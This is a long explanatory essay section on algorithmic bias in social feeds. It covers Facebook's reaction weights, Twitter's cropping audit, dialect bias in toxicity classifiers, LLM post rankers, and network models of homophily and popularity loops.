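A BuzzFeed post that year titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant and every share had no text, the post would have earned 545,000 points before multipliers, while 29,000 likes would have earned 29,000. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a stake in the issue because BuzzFeed depended on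 Facebook for traffic, but Facebook's own data scientists took the complaint seriously. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

Emoji reactions had a high value even before the 2018 change. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post investigation based on internal documents, traced how Facebook changed it:

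| Period | Value of an "angry" reaction, in likes | Value of a "love" reaction, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

The technology site Techdirt criticized the Post's headline in *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, objecting that Facebook had raised the value of all five new emoji, not just the angry one. Usage figures support the criticism. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, according to a 2020 document. At five points per click, "angry" would have contributed about 2 billion points a week and "love" 55 billion. But Facebook's researchers found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

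Facebook staff could push such posts down by halving the score of any that the company considered harmful, but another design decision weakened this measure. Most posts scored a few hundred, so halving sent them far down the feed. Scores had no upper limit, however, and a few posts scored as much as a billion, which was enough to put them at the top even after halving.

These documents show that designers' weights made the feed angrier, but they contain much less evidence about prejudice. Hagey and Horwitz mention race only in connection with Peretti's complaint, which also covered junk science and gross images. The category of toxic posts probably included abuse of ethnic and religious groups, but the published findings do not separate it from other abuse or compare the reach of posts by people of different races or religions. Anger also need not involve prejudice. One Facebook employee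 pointed out that posts provoking anger could be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes, and someone who clicks "angry" on a report of a racist attack is not expressing prejudice.

The multipliers for close relationships might have affected groups more directly. Because close friends often share a race or religion, the multipliers could have contributed to the own-group gap that Agan and colleagues found on Facebook in 2020.

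Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had grown for decades before Facebook existed. The Texas broadcaster KVIA reported that Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, which supports the multipliers better than it supports giving a comment 30 points.

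When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions when ranking posts, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity stayed the same. This is good evidence that the designers were partly responsible, because the improvement came from changing a single weight. Users also contributed, since the weight had its effect only because of how they reacted to posts.

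Facebook said in October 2021 that the angry reaction still had a weight of zero in its feed ranking. It does not publish its weights, but X does. X cut the weight of a reply in August 2026, which shows that staff still make large changes to the weights.

### Twitter's cropping tool

From 2018 to 2021, Twitter used software to decide which part of a photograph people saw in their feeds. A model trained on recordings of where people looked scored each point in the picture by how likely it was to draw attention, and the software cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the software had kept a lighter-skinned person and cropped out a darker-skinned one.

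Individual examples could not show whether this was systematic, so Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) ran a larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They used photographs of celebrities labelled as Black or white and as male or female. They drew one photograph at random from each of two groups, joined the pair side by side and recorded which person had the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. A tool that favoured neither group would pick each one 50 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

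Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported most of the results as distances from 50 percent, which correspond to these shares:

| Groups compared | Share of pairs in which the first group was favoured |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White and Black people | 54% |
| White and Black women | 57% |
| White and Black men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% |

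The racial gap depended partly on how the researchers set up the test. When they scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the tool favoured Black men over white men and the gap between white and Black women shrank, but the gap between women and men remained. Yee and colleagues suggest that the model responded to contrast, since many of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds against which light skin stands out. They call this speculative and add that it would not excuse the result.

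Users had also complained that the tool cropped women's pictures to their bodies. In a sample of 100 photographs of each gender, the tool cropped away from the head in about three per group, usually to something like the number on a sports shirt. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference between the groups. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an outside audit of tools from Twitter, Google and Apple, examined a harder case, full-length photographs of people in front of logo-covered backdrops. It also reported racial and gender biases in which faces the tools kept when cropping a strip of three.

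Yee and colleagues blame part of the problem on using only the highest-scoring point. If one face scores 0.51 and another 0.49, the software always keeps the first, so everyone sees the same crop each time the picture is shared. Small gaps in predicted clicks have a similar effect on the order of posts in a feed. Choosing between the faces at random, in proportion to their scores, would keep the second face 49 percent of the time, but users could not predict how their pictures would look.

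The researchers' main objection applied even to a tool with no measurable gap between groups. The meaning of cropping a Black person out of a photograph depends on whether the caption is about software engineers or criminals, and the tool could not distinguish the two cases. The researchers recommended giving users more control. Twitter agreed that cropping was "a decision best made by people" and in May 2021 began showing standard-sized photographs in full.

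Twitter's engineers decided that a picture needed one best crop and that eye movements could identify it. They wrote no rule about race or gender. Eye movements are quick reactions, so the case also fits the theory that systems learn bias from fast behaviour. The case is unusual mainly because Twitter could remove the automated decision without losing much, whereas a feed still needs some way to choose among millions of candidate posts.

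### Whether uniform teams cause the bias

Many people who blame designers also blame the make-up of their teams. They argue that a team whose members all have similar backgrounds won't notice when a filter hides gay weddings or a crop removes dark-skinned faces.

People who build AI systems often believe that diverse teams help prevent bias. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 software professionals at a company operating in Brazil and Portugal, and concluded that diverse teams guard against bias. Practitioners in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) likewise said that uniform teams were less likely to question assumptions in their data and requirements. Interviews like these record what staff believe, so they cannot show whether diverse teams build fairer software.

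*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) provides only weak evidence for the effect in its title. In the experiment, 27 pairs of students rated possible features of a bank's loan software, including eight that would promote fairness and eight that would threaten it. Pairs with at least one LGBTQ member made the fair choice for 6.92 of these 16 features on average, and the other pairs for 6.50. The pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected more of the harmful features, but the other pairs gave top priority to more of the helpful ones. The researchers chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after the task, and they did not test whether chance could explain the differences, which it easily could with so few pairs.

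The strongest evidence is against this view. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 engineers each write a program to predict people's mathematics scores from biographical details. They randomly assigned each engineer either representative or distorted training data. The distorted data caused most of the bias in the predictions. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with less implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased programs.

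Diversity did help when programs' predictions were averaged. Two men's programs tended to make similar errors, so combining a man's program with a woman's gave more accurate predictions than combining two men's. Reminding engineers about bias also improved accuracy, though mostly by making the predictions less erratic. Technical advice reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it.

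The experiment was a narrow test of the argument about teams. The engineers worked alone, and only about 5 percent were Black or Latino. They also did not choose what to predict or which data to use, whereas the decisions at TikTok and Facebook were about rules and goals. A varied team might still catch problems when rules and goals are set.

Staff who notice a problem may not be able to fix it, however. A source told Köver and Reuter that TikTok's staff had repeatedly objected to the limits on disabled people, and that decision-makers in China had dismissed their objections. In 2019, Facebook staff proposed reducing the value of angry reactions, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. Zuckerberg also declined to extend a change that reduced the spread of false posts if doing so would noticeably reduce interaction. More varied teams would have made little difference in these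 cases unless their members had the authority to change the rules.

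## The view that training data teaches systems stereotypes

Nobody writes down the associations that a model learns from examples, so they are harder to notice and remove than the written rules that TikTok's staff objected to. The models that check and rank posts learn from large collections of text and pictures that people wrote, took or labelled. If those people linked a dialect with rudeness, or women's bodies with sex, a model can pick up the link and apply it to a new post before anyone has clicked on it. A feed could then treat groups differently even if its users reacted without prejudice and its designers wrote even-handed rules.

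### Labels that marked a dialect as offensive

The best-documented case is toxicity classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a text is to be abusive or offensive. Developers pay annotators to label thousands of posts, then train a model to predict the labels. The model learns which features distinguish the posts labelled toxic from the rest, and these may include words that are ordinary in one group's speech.

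Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect that is common among African Americans but not limited to them. Annotators had labelled such tweets "offensive" or "abusive" much more often than others, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.35. The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it gave the label to tweets that annotators had not given it:

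| Training data | Label | Wrongly labelled, African American English | Wrongly labelled, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| About 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate overall on African American English (94.3 percent) than on white-aligned English (87.5 percent), so a check of overall accuracy would have missed the problem. Both figures can be right only if annotators had marked at least 87 percent of the African American English tweets in the test as offensive. That collection came from Twitter searches for terms in a database of hate speech, which left the classifier with few harmless examples of the dialect to learn from.

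The gap was smaller on ordinary tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The same classifier rated tweets by African American users 20.0 percent likely to be offensive on average, compared with 13.5 percent for tweets by white users. Sap and colleagues interpret this as bias because they assume, but did not test, that neither group's tweets are in fact more offensive.

When researchers asked annotators to rate tweets in African American English without further information, the annotators said 42.5 percent could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1 percent when the researchers told them the dialect, and to 30.1 percent when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some annotators may have changed their ratings only to avoid looking prejudiced. But the drop suggests that many of the original labels came from people who did not recognise the dialect and need not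 have been hostile to its speakers.

Annotators' hostility probably contributed too. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe a later study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found the same kind of bias in all five.

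### From a score to fewer readers

A classifier's score affects a feed only when the platform acts on it, for instance by ranking posts lower if they score above a threshold. Suppose a platform halves the views of every post its classifier marks as offensive. Two groups of authors each publish 1,000 harmless posts that would otherwise get 100 views each. With the error rates of 46.3 and 9.0 percent, 463 of the first group's posts and 90 of the second's lose half their views. The averages fall to about 77 and 96 views, so the first group gets a fifth fewer. If the classifier instead marked 20.0 and 13.5 percent of the posts, the averages would be 90 and about 93, a difference of less than 4 percent.

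Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that the widely used model toxic-bert scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". He argues that the greater harm comes from the seemingly neutral threshold that people set. However, an average ratio doesn't show how many posts would cross that threshold. If typical scores were 0.05 and 0.09, for example, and the threshold were 0.5, most posts in both dialects would fall below it.

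Commercial moderation tools have similar faults. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The services often treated words for groups, such as "black", as signs of hate speech. They flagged too much content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, including replies that argued against hatred. They also missed hatred expressed without slurs or group names. As a result, a group's own posts can reach fewer readers while attacks on it stay in the feed.

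How well a model judges language depends heavily on the examples it has learned from. Harmless swearing is common in training data, but reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with affection or pride, are rare. In an earlier test that Sabadin and colleagues describe, four classifiers handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly judged only about 18 to 40 percent of harmless reclaimed slurs.

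Platforms are now replacing older classifiers with large language models, which can follow a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. None reliably matched the judgments of annotators from the communities concerned, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, information a moderation system often lacks. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were already old at the time of the study.

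Better models have not improved results equally across languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages on pairs of similar-looking messages, one harmful and one harmless. The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

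### Photographs rated "racy"

Image classifiers learn from labelled pictures in much the same way. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, some of which rate how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture is. Microsoft's tool classified a medical photograph of a breast examination as explicitly sexual with 82 percent confidence. It rated a picture of two women in underwear 96 percent for raciness and one of two men in underwear 14 percent.

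One of the journalists, the AI entrepreneur Gianluca Mauro, then photographed himself bare-chested in long trousers and scored below 22 percent. His score rose to 97 percent when he put on a bra and to 99 percent when the bra was beside him. The tool had evidently learned to associate bras with sex. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suggested that straight men had probably labelled the training pictures, but the journalists could not check this. Microsoft said its initial results did not suggest that such errors were more common for women.

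Mauro also posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In an hour, the women's picture got eight views and the men's got 655. The difference suggests that LinkedIn limited the women's picture, but this is a single comparison, and LinkedIn did not say whether it used Microsoft's tool. The evidence of demotion is more direct for Instagram, which told the Australian photographer Bec Wood that some of her pictures could stay on her profile but could not appear in Explore, the tab where people discover new accounts. Wood photographs pregnancy and breastfeeding, and Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's tools rated some of her pictures racy, nude or explicitly sexual.

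A platform may also promote the posts that such a classifier flags. In 2020 the research group AlgorithmWatch asked volunteers to follow professional Instagram accounts and recorded which posts appeared at the top of their feeds. *Undress or fail* (Schacht, 2020) analysed the pictures with Google's tool, which rated 42.1 percent of the women's posts and 26.5 percent of the men's as racy, though the women may have posted more revealing pictures. Racy posts made up 38.5 percent of what the accounts published but 48.3 percent of what the volunteers' feeds showed, and the boost was larger for men's posts than for women's. A few volunteers supplied much of the data.

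In *Undress or fail*, the article based on this analysis, the journalist Kayser-Bril pointed to a 2015 patent in which Facebook engineers wrote that the gender, ethnicity and "state of undress" of people in a picture could help predict how much engagement it would get. Facebook, which owned Instagram, called the research flawed and denied that swimwear affected ranking.

A picture's labels can also be accurate but one-sided. *New publication shows gender bias in image recognition systems*, from the German social science institute GESIS, summarises a 2020 study of photographs of members of the US Congress. Commercial tools gave pictures of women three times as many labels about physical appearance as they gave pictures of men. A feed that used such labels to match posts with readers might recommend a woman's speech to people interested in hairstyles and a man's to people interested in politics.

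### Language models in working feeds

Some platforms now use language models to find or rank posts as well as to screen them. In March 2026, LinkedIn described a system that uses embeddings from a large language model to find posts by people a member doesn't follow. VentureBeat's *How LinkedIn replaced five feed retrieval systems with one LLM model* reports that this system replaced several separate ones. ByteByteGo's *How LinkedIn Feed Uses LLMs to Serve 1.3 Billion Users* explains that LinkedIn turns each post's text, author information and engagement counts into a short passage for the model, and does the same with each member's profile, work history and past engagement.

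The system can guess a new member's interests from the profile alone. Grundy made similar guesses from a first name, but this system's associations come from training data. According to *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026), a newer LinkedIn model assesses how well posts match a member's details, including location, job title, seniority and education. A degree from a women's college could act as a proxy for gender in such a profile, but that alone does not settle the dispute over whether LinkedIn's feed disadvantages women.

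X has gone further by using a language model to rank posts. According to *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), Elon Musk announced in October 2025 that Grok would take over ranking, and by November it was ordering both of X's main feeds. The Grok-based model still ranks posts by predicted engagement. On Bluesky, a smaller network, people can describe the feed they want to Attie, a tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude.

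An LLM ranker can choose posts by reading them, without any record of how people have reacted. Whatever basis it uses to prefer one post to another may favour some authors.

### Choosing ten posts from every hundred

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, measured this with 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had stated their age, gender, race and six other traits in a survey. They divided the posts by date into 100 sets of 100 and asked GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to each choose ten from every set. GPT-4o Mini, released in 2024, was already old, and newer models may have different preferences.

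The study tested each model on six tasks: ranking the posts without further guidance, and picking those that would interest a general audience, become popular, attract engagement, inform people or start a debate. It also gave each model five levels of information: the text alone, the text with details of the author's account, the text with likes and reposts, all of these together, and all of these plus the author's nine survey answers.

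Given only the text, the models tended to choose longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, especially about news and social issues. The chosen posts also came from a different mix of authors than the rest. In the table below, a gap is a group's share of the chosen posts minus its share of the posts the models passed over.

| Authors | Average gap, text only | Models with a reliable gap after controlling for content |
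|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | +3.5 points | All three |
| Aged 25 to 34 | −2.7 points | All three |
| Men | Positive for Claude and Gemini, slightly negative for GPT-4o Mini | All three, but smaller |
| Black | −1.6 to −2.7 points, depending on the model | Claude only |

These gaps are proportionally larger for small groups. Black authors made up 8.6 percent of the panel. If they wrote the same share of the posts, an average gap of 2.1 points means the models were about a quarter less likely to choose a post by a Black author than one by anyone else. That estimate is based on 86 people. Asian authors did better than average with all three models, but the panel included only 17 of them.

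The gender gap varied greatly with the goal. Averaged over the three models, men's advantage was close to zero when the goal was popularity or engagement, but 11.5 points when it was debate. GPT-4o Mini favoured women by 7 points when asked for engaging posts and men by 7.3 points when asked for posts that would generate debate. Across all nine traits, the average gap was 3.1 points for debate and 2.6 for information, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 for popularity, engagement and general interest.

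### How a preference for news favours older authors

A ranker can favour an age group without any information about age. Pagan and colleagues found that 15.3 percent of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 were about news and social issues, compared with 48.7 percent of posts by authors aged 65 and over. Such posts made up 34.7 percent of all posts. When the models had no goal beyond ranking, the news share was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they chose than among the rest. Since they chose a tenth of all posts, these figures imply that they chose about 17 percent of news posts and 6 percent of others.

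Suppose a ranker applies those two rates to 1,000 posts from each age group:

| Authors | News posts | Other posts | News posts chosen | Other posts chosen | Total chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 | 153 | 847 | 26 | 51 | 77 |
| Aged 65 and over | 487 | 513 | 83 | 31 | 114 |

The older authors get nearly one and a half times as many recommendations as younger ones, although the ranker treats news posts the same regardless of the author's age. Topic is a proxy for age here, so deleting birth dates would change nothing. The figure for the youngest authors is rough because only 16 people in the panel were under 25.

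In this simplified case, comparing posts on the same topic would make the age gap disappear. Pagan and colleagues made a similar comparison for the real choices, adjusting for topic, length, tone and other features of the text. Before the adjustment, they found 78 statistically significant links between an author's traits and a model's choices. After it, the typical link was about a third smaller, and 25 were no longer significant. For example, the measure of Claude's preference for men's posts fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

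The models may therefore respond to something about the authors' language that these measures did not capture. There is little evidence that they recognised the authors' race. When the researchers asked them to guess it from a post, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini usually refused, and Claude correctly identified 96 percent of white authors but only 17 percent of Black authors, mostly because it guessed "white" so often. A model might still use patterns linked to race even if it refuses to guess an author's race or guesses wrong.

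Controlling for content can also understate bias. One of the features was a toxicity score from a tool made by Unitary, the developer of toxic-bert. If the tool scores African American English too high, as toxic-bert does, adjusting for its scores could wrongly remove part of a racial gap.

### What likes add and what names of groups do not

Giving the models likes, reposts and follower counts generally widened the existing gaps. These numbers bring users' past behaviour, and any prejudice in it, back into the ranking. When the models had only the text, the posts they chose came from accounts with an average of about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for the posts they passed over. The average for chosen posts rose to about 116,000 when the models also had likes and reposts. A few very large accounts contribute much of these averages, since the median author had 133 followers.

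Authors in the highest income group had an advantage of 3.7 points with text alone and 6.8 points with all the information. Older authors, by contrast, lost part of their advantage when engagement figures appeared, and the gap for Black authors barely changed, from −2.1 to −2.4 points.

Telling the models each author's race, gender, age and other traits made little further difference. When the goal was engagement, the text accounted for 29 percent of the total skew, the platform's figures for 58 percent and the traits for 13 percent. When the goal was debate, the text accounted for 72 percent and the traits for 13 percent. The researchers always added the traits last, so they did not test how much the traits would matter to a model that had only the text. The result therefore does not show that disclosure is safe in general, but it does show that withholding identity is a weak remedy when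 most of the skew comes from other information.

### An earlier audit with guessed identities

*Polarization by Default*, published in April 2026, used the same six goals and closely related models on posts from Twitter, Bluesky and Reddit. The models made 54,000 selections, ten in each of 100 rounds for each of 54 combinations of model, platform and goal. The paper describes 540,000 selections, but that is the number of posts the models had to choose from.

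The models received only the text of each post, cut off after 200 characters, and tended to prefer more polarised posts on all three platforms. Asking the models simply to rank the posts, without giving a goal, produced one of the strongest preferences. On Twitter, it raised the share of news by about 35 percentage points and lowered the share of posts about daily life by about 24. People who write mainly about their families or their day would lose readers under this ranking.

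The results for race and gender were less clear. Claude chose fewer posts by women, as in the later study, while Gemini slightly favoured women, though its newer version did the opposite with different posts. The audit found no gap for authors from racial and ethnic minorities. However, it relied on two other language models to infer the authors' identities from their profiles and posts, and their labels for minority status differed for nearly half the authors. The same words might also influence both the labels and the ranking. Grouping all minorities together could also hide gaps that cancel out, since the later study found gaps in opposite directions for Black and Asian authors.

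Neither audit traced the models' preferences to particular training data. Sap and colleagues could do so for toxicity because they trained the classifiers themselves on labels they could inspect, but outsiders cannot do this with commercial models. A preference for news may come from the text the models first learned from. It may instead come from later training in which developers rewarded the answers they wanted, in which case it would be partly the developers' choice.

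## The view that skew can arise without prejudice

Skew can arise without prejudice or stereotype, as the example of the Sabbath and the newest-first feed showed. Researchers have traced such skew to how people form connections, the advantages of early popularity and the prices advertisers pay. Much of the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations, which show that such skew is possible but not how common it is.

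### Friends of friends

Platforms often suggest accounts to follow from among the contacts of a person's contacts. These suggestions also affect the main feed, because many of its posts come from accounts the person follows. The suggestions build on homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. Homophily need not involve dislike of outsiders. Adleyba and Varol (2026) point out in *Who Belongs Together?* that it can come from personal preference or from social settings that bring similar people together.

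Suppose 80 percent of a network's users belong to a majority and 20 percent to a minority, and they meet at random. People from the same group always connect when they meet, while people from different groups connect half the time, perhaps because they speak different first languages. Both groups follow the same rule, but majority members connect in 90 percent of their meetings and minority members in only 60 percent. The gap arises because most of the people a minority member meets belong to the other group.

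The platform then starts suggesting a random contact of a random contact, and users accept suggestions by the same rule as before.

| | Minority's share |
|---|---|
| All users | 20.0% |
| Contacts that users gain through random meetings | 14.3% |
| People the platform suggests | 14.6% |
| Suggested people whom users accept | 10.6% |

Friend suggestions include too few minority members because a path through a friend is more likely to end at someone with many connections. Users then favour their own group a second time when deciding which suggestions to accept.

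Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau studied this mechanism in *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks* (2018). They built on the model in Avin and colleagues' *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks* (2015), which combines a minority group, homophily and a "rich get richer" effect. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) sets out the rules. Each newcomer either picks an existing user at random or copies one of a random user's connections, which favours people who already have many. If the two belong to different groups, the connection forms only with a certain probability. In the version with recommendations, some connections are instead made to a contact's contact, and those between groups are subject to the same probability.

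In networks like these, the number of accounts with k connections is roughly proportional to k raised to the power −β. A larger β means very popular accounts are rarer. *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks* (Stoica, 2023) proves that β is larger for the minority than for the majority, and that recommendations widen the difference. Suppose, for example, that the minority owns 30 percent of accounts with at least 100 connections. If β is 3.2 for the minority and 2.8 for the majority, the minority's share of accounts with at least 1,000 connections is about 15 percent. If recommendations move the values to 3.4 and 2.6, that share drops to 6 percent.

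The researchers also collected likes and comments among 550,000 Instagram users, dating from before the service began suggesting accounts. Martineau (2018) reports in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* that men were 1.2 times as likely to engage with men's photographs as with women's, while women were 1.1 times as likely to engage with women's as with men's. Women made up 54 percent of the users but apparently only 48 percent of those with at least ten likes or comments. The researchers then applied two standard recommendation methods to the data. Among the accounts that each method would suggest to at least ten people, women's share was 36 percent with a method based on mutual contacts and 30 percent with a two-step random walk. Martineau describes these figures as percentages of women, but the 48 percent for women and the matching 52 percent for men add up to 100,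 which suggests that the figures are each gender's share of the accounts.

Women were the majority in this sample, so the Instagram result is not an example of the theorem about minorities. If both genders had favoured their own equally, the model would have predicted an advantage for women. Men's slightly stronger preference for men reversed that advantage. Better photographs might explain why men started ahead, but they don't easily explain why the gap grew, because the two methods used only data on who had engaged with whom. The study did not cover Instagram's own suggestions, which may have worked differently.

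### When a minority gains

In later simulations, researchers found that a small group can also have the advantage. For *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (2021), Fabbri, Croci and colleagues started with data on 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network. They divided the users into two groups by age, then changed the groups' sizes and connections to create several versions of the network. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of users received three suggestions of friends of friends and accepted one on average.

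In the simulation, a minority received more than its share of suggestions when its members mainly connected with each other, and less when they mainly connected with outsiders. The minority gained even when both groups kept 90 percent of their connections inside the group. To reach 90 percent, a group that makes up 30 percent of users needs a much stronger preference for its own members than one that makes up 70 percent. However, the simulated users accepted suggestions without regard to group, so the simulation left out the second round of own-group preference that hurt the minority in the example above.

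Few members of the minority shared in its gain. In a version with a 10 percent minority, two of the four recommendation methods gave more than three-quarters of the minority's exposure to its best-connected 1 percent after five rounds. Measuring exposure only by group would show the minority's gain but not how unevenly it was distributed.

Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021) report in *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that the majority's behaviour matters more than the minority's. They simulated networks of 2,000 people and ranked them with PageRank, known for its use in Google's search engine, and Who-to-Follow, a method associated with Twitter. The top ranks usually contained too few people from the minority when the majority connected mostly with its own members, and too many when it connected mostly with outsiders. Longer lists seldom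 helped, since a minority underrepresented in the top 5 percent could still be underrepresented in the top 80 percent.

Espín-Noboa and colleagues suggest that members of a minority could improve their position by connecting more with each other. This would put the burden on the people who are already disadvantaged and make the network more divided. Their model assumes that everyone in a group has the same preferences and includes only one trait at a time, so it cannot describe, for example, the position of Black women.

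Studies disagree about whether friend-of-friend links divide groups further. Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018), in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, found that such links can greatly amplify a small preference for one's own group. *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022) found that they can make networks more mixed. Both can happen in the example with the 20 percent minority, where minority members are 11.1 percent of a majority member's existing contacts and 13.6 percent of the people suggested, so accepting suggestions without regard to group would make the network slightly more mixed. But if majority members accept suggested minority members only half as often as suggested majority members, their new contacts are 7.3 percent minority.

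Replacing software with human recommenders does not necessarily solve the problem. Users of Bluesky compile "starter packs", lists of accounts for newcomers to follow. Adleyba and Varol describe an earlier study in which these lists accounted for up to 43 percent of daily follows at their peak and brought more followers to the people on them. In their own sample of 2,718 packs, members tended to post about the same subjects as the pack's compiler, and members and compilers were more likely to follow each other than people outside the pack were. The researchers also used software to infer demographic traits, and found that how closely members resembled the compiler depended on the trait and the pack's topic.

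### Unequal contacts without homophily

*Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of a professional network in which inequality can grow even if nobody prefers their own group. Each person belongs to a privileged or an unprivileged group, wants one job opportunity, and passes any extra ones to their contacts. Each contact takes some effort, so two people connect only when both expect to benefit.

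Suppose 60 percent of the privileged group and 20 percent of the other hear of a job through family or school. A privileged contact passes on word of a job 10 percent of the time, and an unprivileged contact does so 1 percent of the time. Making a contact takes effort worth 2 percentage points of a person's chance of hearing of a job. A contact helps only those who haven't already heard of one, who make up 40 percent of the privileged group. For a privileged person, a privileged contact therefore adds 4 points and an unprivileged contact adds 0.4, which is less than the effort is worth, so privileged people connect only with each other. Unprivileged people would gain 0.8 points from one another, so they make no contacts. With one contact each, the privileged group's chance rises to 64 percent, while the other group's stays at 20 percent.

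The two groups end up separate, even though everyone would connect with anyone useful enough. An observer who saw only the finished network could wrongly conclude that people preferred their own group. The result is theoretical and holds only if the groups start out unequal enough.

### How an early lead grows

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour items that already have a lot of engagement. For the two cooks, the resulting loop of exposure and success magnified a slight bias among viewers. It can also magnify a lead when viewers have no bias.

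Suppose two groups of authors write equally good posts, but one group joined the platform slightly earlier and has 55 of the first 100 likes. The feed divides exposure in proportion to the square of each group's total likes, which favours the leader. Users give another 100 likes in each round, and because the posts are equally good, each group's share of the new likes matches its share of exposure. In the first round, the leader's share of exposure is 55² / (55² + 45²), or 59.9 percent.

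| Round | Leader's share of exposure and new likes | Leader's share of all likes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 55.0% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 64.6% | 59.8% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 62.1% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 64.3% |
| 5 | 76.4% | 66.3% |

If exposure were proportional to likes, the leader would stay at 55 percent. The feed widens the lead only because it gives the leader more than a proportional share of exposure. Ranked lists often do this, since a post with a slightly higher score is placed higher and gets much more attention.

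*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates two groups that start with 496 and 504 users. Each newcomer joins a group with a probability equal to that group's current share of users. Chance can move the split either way, but the larger group's share does not grow on average.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated the popularity loop with a million film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. Men were 72 percent of the 6,040 users and gave 75 percent of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers trained a recommender on the ratings, produced a list of films for every user and simulated which films the user would pick. Films higher on the list were more likely to be picked. The researchers then added estimated ratings for the picked films to the data before the next round.

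In a simulation by Mansoury and colleagues, all three recommendation methods came to suggest more popular films over time. Women's records also changed more than men's. The mix of genres in women's records moved towards the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings, while men's moved slightly away from it. This happened because men had supplied most of the data, even though the methods had no rule about gender. But the simulated users chose films by their place on the list, whether or not they would have liked them. Real women could ignore unsuitable suggestions, which would weaken the effect. Mansoury and colleagues note that the simulation measured changes in the system's record of people's tastes, not in the tastes themselves.

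Missing data can also create a feedback loop. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains that content with less exposure generates less data, which reinforces the model's initial bias. If a new author's first three posts happen to do badly, the system may underestimate the author and show too few later posts to correct the estimate. Platforms can counter this by deliberately showing posts whose appeal is still uncertain.

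In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simple collaborative-filtering model to reproduce a gender gap they had observed in YouTube's recommendations. This does not establish that YouTube's gap arose the same way.

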